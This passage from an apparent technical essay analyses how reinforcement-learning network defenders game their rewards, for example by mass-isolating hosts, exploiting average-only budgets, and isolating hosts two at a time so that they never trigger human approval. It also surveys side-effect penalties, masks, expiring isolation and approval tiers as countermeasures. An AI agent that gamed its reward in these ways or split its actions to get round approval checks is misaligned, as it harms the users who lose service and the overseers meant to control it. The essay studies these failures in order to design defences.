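User agents and test requests can't detect damage to services they don't use. CyberChainBench replays transactions that call the same entry point as the attack, so a patch could break another part of the contract without losing credit. *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (2025) reports that a manual inspection of 111 patches that blocked their exploits found three that broke legitimate functions. That is a small number, but a defender on a company network could disconnect backup servers, month-end accounting jobs and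 emergency systems and still pass if none of them received requests during the simulated episode.

### Training under a budget

Charges require the designer to choose a price for each lost hour. Constrained training replaces the price with a limit. Let *G* be the return of an episode and *D* the number of host-steps offline. With a budget of 50, the task is to maximise E[*G*] subject to E[*D*] ≤ 50. The usual method combines the two in a Lagrangian,

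*L*(π, λ) = E[*G*] − λ(E[*D*] − 50), with λ ≥ 0.

Training alternates between two updates. It changes the policy π to increase *L*, and then adjusts λ according to how much isolation the latest episodes contained:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(*D̄* − 50)),

where *D̄* is their average number of host-steps offline and η is a small step size. If the defender exceeds the budget, λ rises and isolation becomes more expensive. So λ is a recurring charge that the algorithm sets for itself. In the ten-host model, mass isolation stops paying once λ passes 0.003, the break-even charge in the worked example.

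The budget limits only the average over episodes, so a defender can still shut down the whole network in some of them. Mass isolation uses 10 × 100 = 1,000 host-steps. A defender that uses mass isolation in 5% of episodes and isolates nothing in the rest averages 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 host-steps, exactly the budget. Its mean return is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 97 = 97.15, slightly above the selective policy's 97. If an episode is a day, the whole network is unavailable about 18 days a year.

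The same budget could instead keep one host offline for half of every episode. If the attacks are spread evenly over the hosts, this also gains 0.15 points, so the reward does not favour this milder option. The mean true scores are also almost equal, at about 92.2 for the occasional shutdown and 92.3 for the single host, because the average share of reachable hosts does not show how the losses are distributed. Losing the single host would usually disrupt an organisation less, since staff can work around one missing machine more easily than a missing network.

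Training can also swing between extremes. While λ is below 0.003, the policy moves towards shutting down the network in every episode. Isolation then exceeds the budget, λ rises above 0.003, the policy stops isolating, and λ falls again. Average isolation over all of training may satisfy the budget even if the final saved policy shuts down the whole network.

Stricter limits reduce how often a defender can shut down a network for an entire episode. The figures are calculated for a defender that isolates nothing in the other episodes.

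| Limit | Share of episodes with a total shutdown | Most host-steps in one episode |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 | 5% | 1,000 |
| No more than 1% of episodes above 50 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Average of 50 over the worst 5% of episodes | 0.25% | 1,000 |
| No episode above 50 | 0% | 50 |

The third limit applies conditional value at risk to disruption. Focusing on the worst episodes made mass isolation more attractive when the score measured only security, but makes it far less attractive when the score measures outages.

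A hard limit is the only option that rules out the shutdown completely, and the simulator can enforce it by reconnecting hosts once the budget runs out. It still allows a total outage of five steps. If the budget resets at each episode, a defender could shut everything down for the last five steps of one episode and the first five of the next, making ten steps in a row. Applying the budget to any 100 consecutive steps prevents this, and also makes sense on a real network, which has no episodes.

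A hard limit has the drawback of applying in real emergencies too. Ireland's health service needed far more than five hours offline after its ransomware attack. A budget for average downtime would let a defender reserve isolation for rare, severe attacks, which is a good reason to want one, but it doesn't ensure that the defender will do so.

Unless the simulator enforces a limit directly, training only encourages defenders to comply, and Silva's defenders in CAGE Challenge 4 exceeded their limit on restores in some episodes. A budget for isolation also leaves defenders other ways to cause an outage. Ten restores in CAGE Challenge 4 take hosts offline for a total of 50 host-steps without isolating any of them, so limiting failed requests is safer than limiting a particular action.

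### Penalties for side effects

Penalties and budgets both depend on the designer knowing what to measure. Some researchers have looked for a general penalty that discourages an agent from disrupting its surroundings and doesn't require the designer to list everything that matters.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019), in *Penalizing Side Effects using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, proposed penalising an agent for making states harder to reach. Let *R*(*x*, *s*) be γ^*n*, where *n* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state *x* to state *s*, or 0 if it can never get there. The penalty in state *x*, relative to a baseline state *b*, is the average over all states *s* of

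max(0, *R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*x*, *s*)).

Breaking a vase gives a large penalty because no action can bring back a state with an intact vase. Isolating the ten-host network gives a small penalty if the defender can reconnect it. If one action reconnects all the hosts, every state is at most one step further away, so with γ = 0.99 no term in the penalty exceeds 0.01. Even if the defender has to reconnect the hosts one at a time, the limit is about 0.1. The penalty would be large only if the defender could not reconnect hosts, or if the state recorded the total hours of lost service.

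*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) replaces reachable states with goals. It gives the agent several auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and penalises any change in how well the agent could pursue them. For an action *a* in state *s*, the penalty is proportional to

Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

where *Q*ᵢ is the best return attainable on auxiliary reward *i* after taking that action, and ∅ means doing nothing.

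Suppose one auxiliary reward gives 1 point for every step in which all ten hosts are reachable. With γ = 0.99, a defender that does nothing can attain 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A defender that isolates the network can still attain 99, because it could reconnect everything at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1 point, even if the defender leaves the network offline for the rest of the year. Both methods preserve what the agent could still do, but neither ensures that users have the service they need.

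The result also depends on the baseline. The simplest baseline is the state at the start of the episode, which penalises the agent for every later change, whoever caused it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent beside a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a customer. An eaten dish counts as a loss compared with the starting state, so the agent has a reason to stop the customer from eating it.

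Users constantly change things on a network. Suppose the ten-host model subtracts 0.0001 points per step for each file that didn't exist at the start, and the user of each connected host saves one file per step. These penalties total about 5 points over 100 steps, so the selective policy's return falls from 97 to 92. If nobody can work on an isolated network, no files change and the return stays at 100. The penalty therefore increases the advantage of mass isolation from 3 points to 8. It also rewards a defender for wiping and restoring hosts, which removes users' new files.

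An alternative baseline is the state the network would be in if the defender had done nothing since the start. The penalty then no longer covers users' ordinary work. But an attacker would soon control an undefended network, so penalising every difference from that baseline would also penalise successful defence. Krakovna and colleagues show a related problem, in which an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to match the baseline, where the vase breaks.

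The stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. However, it penalises mass isolation only once, at step 1. After that the defender does nothing, which matches the baseline and so incurs no further penalty. A one-off penalty fails in long episodes, as in the worked example. Turner and colleagues' version also penalises reconnecting the network, because it counts increases as well as decreases in what the agent can attain.

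In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to tell which of two observations came first. If one almost always precedes the other, the change between them is probably irreversible, and the agent can avoid it or be penalized for it. This could help with restoring a host, since the files it deletes don't come back by themselves. Early in training, the classifier would probably miss isolation, because hosts go offline and come back at random.

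These three methods are general-purpose, and their original tests used small grid worlds, puzzles and simple control tasks. For network defence, they seem better suited to preventing wiped disks than long outages.

### Masks and caps

A designer can restrict the defender's actions instead of changing its rewards. A mask removes actions from the defender's options at a given step. Hicks and colleagues recommend masking actions that are impossible in the current state, because trying them wastes training time. Han and colleagues instead gave impossible actions, such as isolating an already isolated node, a reward of −1, the same reward as for losing the critical server.

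Even masking impossible actions can affect what a defender learns. KEEP, for example, has a check that stops it from sending orders to a busy defender. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP four times with the check and four times without it. The defenders trained without it scored higher after 100 updates in every pair of runs, but 63 to 460 points lower from 200 updates onwards.

To prevent mass isolation, the mask also has to remove possible actions. Removing "isolate all" isn't enough, since the defender can isolate hosts one by one. A cap of two isolated hosts at any time would keep at least eight of the ten connected. But the defender could still keep two hosts offline permanently, and on a network with a different layout, everything else might connect through those two. The cap, like a budget, should therefore limit how many users lose service. Any cap slows the response to a fast attack.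 If ransomware appears on five hosts at once, a defender capped at two has to leave three of them connected while it cleans the others.

Another mask allows isolation only on hosts with a recent alert. This blocks a shutdown at step 1 and a shutdown of the whole network after a single alert, but the defender can still shut the network down slowly. Suppose false alarms occur in 2% of steps and each names one of ten hosts at random. A defender that isolates every host with an alert and never reconnects any will respond to about 20 false alarms in 1,000 steps, leaving only about 12% of the hosts online (0.9^20).

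This mask also protects quiet attackers. In CAGE Challenge 4, a fast scan of a host raises an alert 75% of the time and a stealthy one 25% of the time. An attacker that makes three stealthy scans has a 42% chance of raising no alert. Without an alert, the defender could not isolate anything, even if it had other grounds for suspicion.

### Isolation that expires

Automatic reconnection deals with the slow shutdown. Suppose each isolation ends after four steps unless the defender repeats it. This alone hardly affects mass isolation, because the defender can isolate everything again every four steps and still get a return of 100.

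Expiry works much better in combination with other measures. With a one-off charge *k* per host, the defender has to pay again at each renewal, so the charge becomes a recurring one. The break-even value is

*k* = 0.03 × 4/10 = 0.012

for episodes of any length, whereas without expiry it grows with the episode. With the alert mask, no charge is necessary. The defender can renew an isolation only if there is a new alert, and false alarms keep an average of just 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 hosts offline.

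If isolation has a time limit, an infected host can come back online before the defender has cleaned it. In CAGE Challenge 4, for instance, a restore takes five steps, so a four-step isolation would end too early. The time limit has to be longer than the slowest repair, or the simulator has to extend it while a repair is in progress.

### Deciding when to stop watching

Hicks and colleagues mention a formulation by Hammar and Stadler in which the defender chooses between two actions, "continue" and "stop", where stopping means intervening. In this kind of problem, called an optimal stopping problem, the defender watches the network, updates its estimate of the probability that an attack is under way, and intervenes when waiting longer would be worse than acting now.

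A small example shows how this favors waiting for more evidence. Suppose the initial probability of an attack is 1%, and alerts occur in 2% of quiet steps and 50% of steps during an attack. Each alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.5/0.02 = 25. One alert raises the probability to about 20%, and a second at the next step raises it to about 86%. A step without an alert roughly halves the odds.

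With a threshold of 71%, the point at which an immediate shutdown beat an hour's investigation in the earlier example, the defender ignores a single alert but acts on two in quick succession. Waiting for the second alert delays its response to a real attack. On average, the first alert takes two steps to appear, and the second brings the total to at least four.

The two-action formulation does not itself prevent reward hacking. If stopping disconnects the network and the reward ignores service, the best threshold is zero and the defender stops at step 1. The designer still has to include the value of keeping the network running in the reward. But if the policy is a single threshold, a value of zero is much easier to notice than the same policy inside a neural network. An attacker who knows the threshold could set off enough alerts to cause a shutdown.

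### Human approval

The remaining option is to let the defender take minor actions alone but require a person's approval for drastic ones. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system built this way. A policy trained with PPO investigates alerts and has only five actions. It can query a machine's monitoring software, the user account directory, a threat-intelligence service or the firewall, or it can finish with a verdict. A mask prevents a verdict until at least two sources support it. A language model then explains the recommendation to an analyst.

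The system sorts its responses into three tiers. It gathers information without asking for approval. It takes reversible containment steps, such as quarantining a mailbox, after a second language model has checked the evidence. It disconnects a host or shuts down part of the network only after a person presses a button. Vallabhaneni and colleagues class disconnection as irreversible, which is sensible because it can do lasting harm. But they also state that every change to the infrastructure needs approval, which contradicts the second tier.

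The design also includes an undo script for every action and a simulated copy of the network for testing responses before they are carried out. Such a test could, for example, prevent the defender from quarantining the only server that translates internet addresses. The evaluation covers detection and speed but doesn't measure how much disruption these features prevent. In tests on recorded network traffic, 91% of the attacks that the policy reported were real, so about one report in 11 was a false alarm that the analyst would have to catch.

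Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.3 seconds from detection to human approval. Their breakdown of that time stops when the explanation is ready and leaves out the person's decision, which is likely to take much longer. At Ireland's health service, more than half an hour passed between the discovery of encrypted servers and the decision to disconnect.

How long a delay is acceptable? In the earlier example, a shutdown costs €2.4 million. Suppose an approver takes *d* hours and always decides correctly, while a real attack does €*D* million of damage per hour. Waiting has an expected cost of *p*(2.4 + *Dd*) million, where *p* is the probability that the attack is real. This is less than the cost of an immediate shutdown when

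*d* < 2.4(1 − *p*)/(*pD*).

| Probability that the attack is real | Longest useful wait at €1m per hour | Longest useful wait at €10m per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 hours 36 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 0.5 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 0.9 | 16 minutes | Under 2 minutes |

A defender has plenty of time to ask for approval when an alert is uncertain or an attack is slow. If it has strong evidence of a fast attack, it would need approval almost immediately, and it probably won't get that at three in the morning.

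If the approval threshold applies to each request separately, a defender can isolate two hosts at a time and never need permission, so the threshold has to count every host already offline. Supervisors may also start approving requests without reading them if the defender asks constantly.

Even correct instructions from a supervisor may not take effect. Rice and colleagues gave two defenders in CAGE Challenge 4 a scripted supervisor that could see which hosts the attacker held and ordered the defenders to restore them. The simulator ignores orders to busy defenders, so against an aggressive attacker only 61% of the orders to KEEP and 36% of those to H-MARL Expert took effect. When the supervisor waited until each defender was free, about 99% took effect, and the scores improved by 173 and 316 points. Against the standard attacker, orders sent without waiting made H-MARL Expert's score 24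 points worse than with no supervisor, because the penalties for restoring hosts outweighed the points recovered. The supervisor was a script, not a person, but any approval system needs to queue its instructions and confirm that they ran.

A designer can also combine expiry with approval by letting the defender isolate hosts immediately and ending the isolation after an hour unless a person extends it. The defender can then respond to fast attacks without waiting for approval, and the time limit reduces the harm from a mistake. As the earlier example showed, a shutdown that will soon be reversed is also justified on much weaker evidence. An attacker who learned to trigger false alerts could still cause an hour's outage each time, so the designer would also have to limit how often the defender can isolate hosts without approval.
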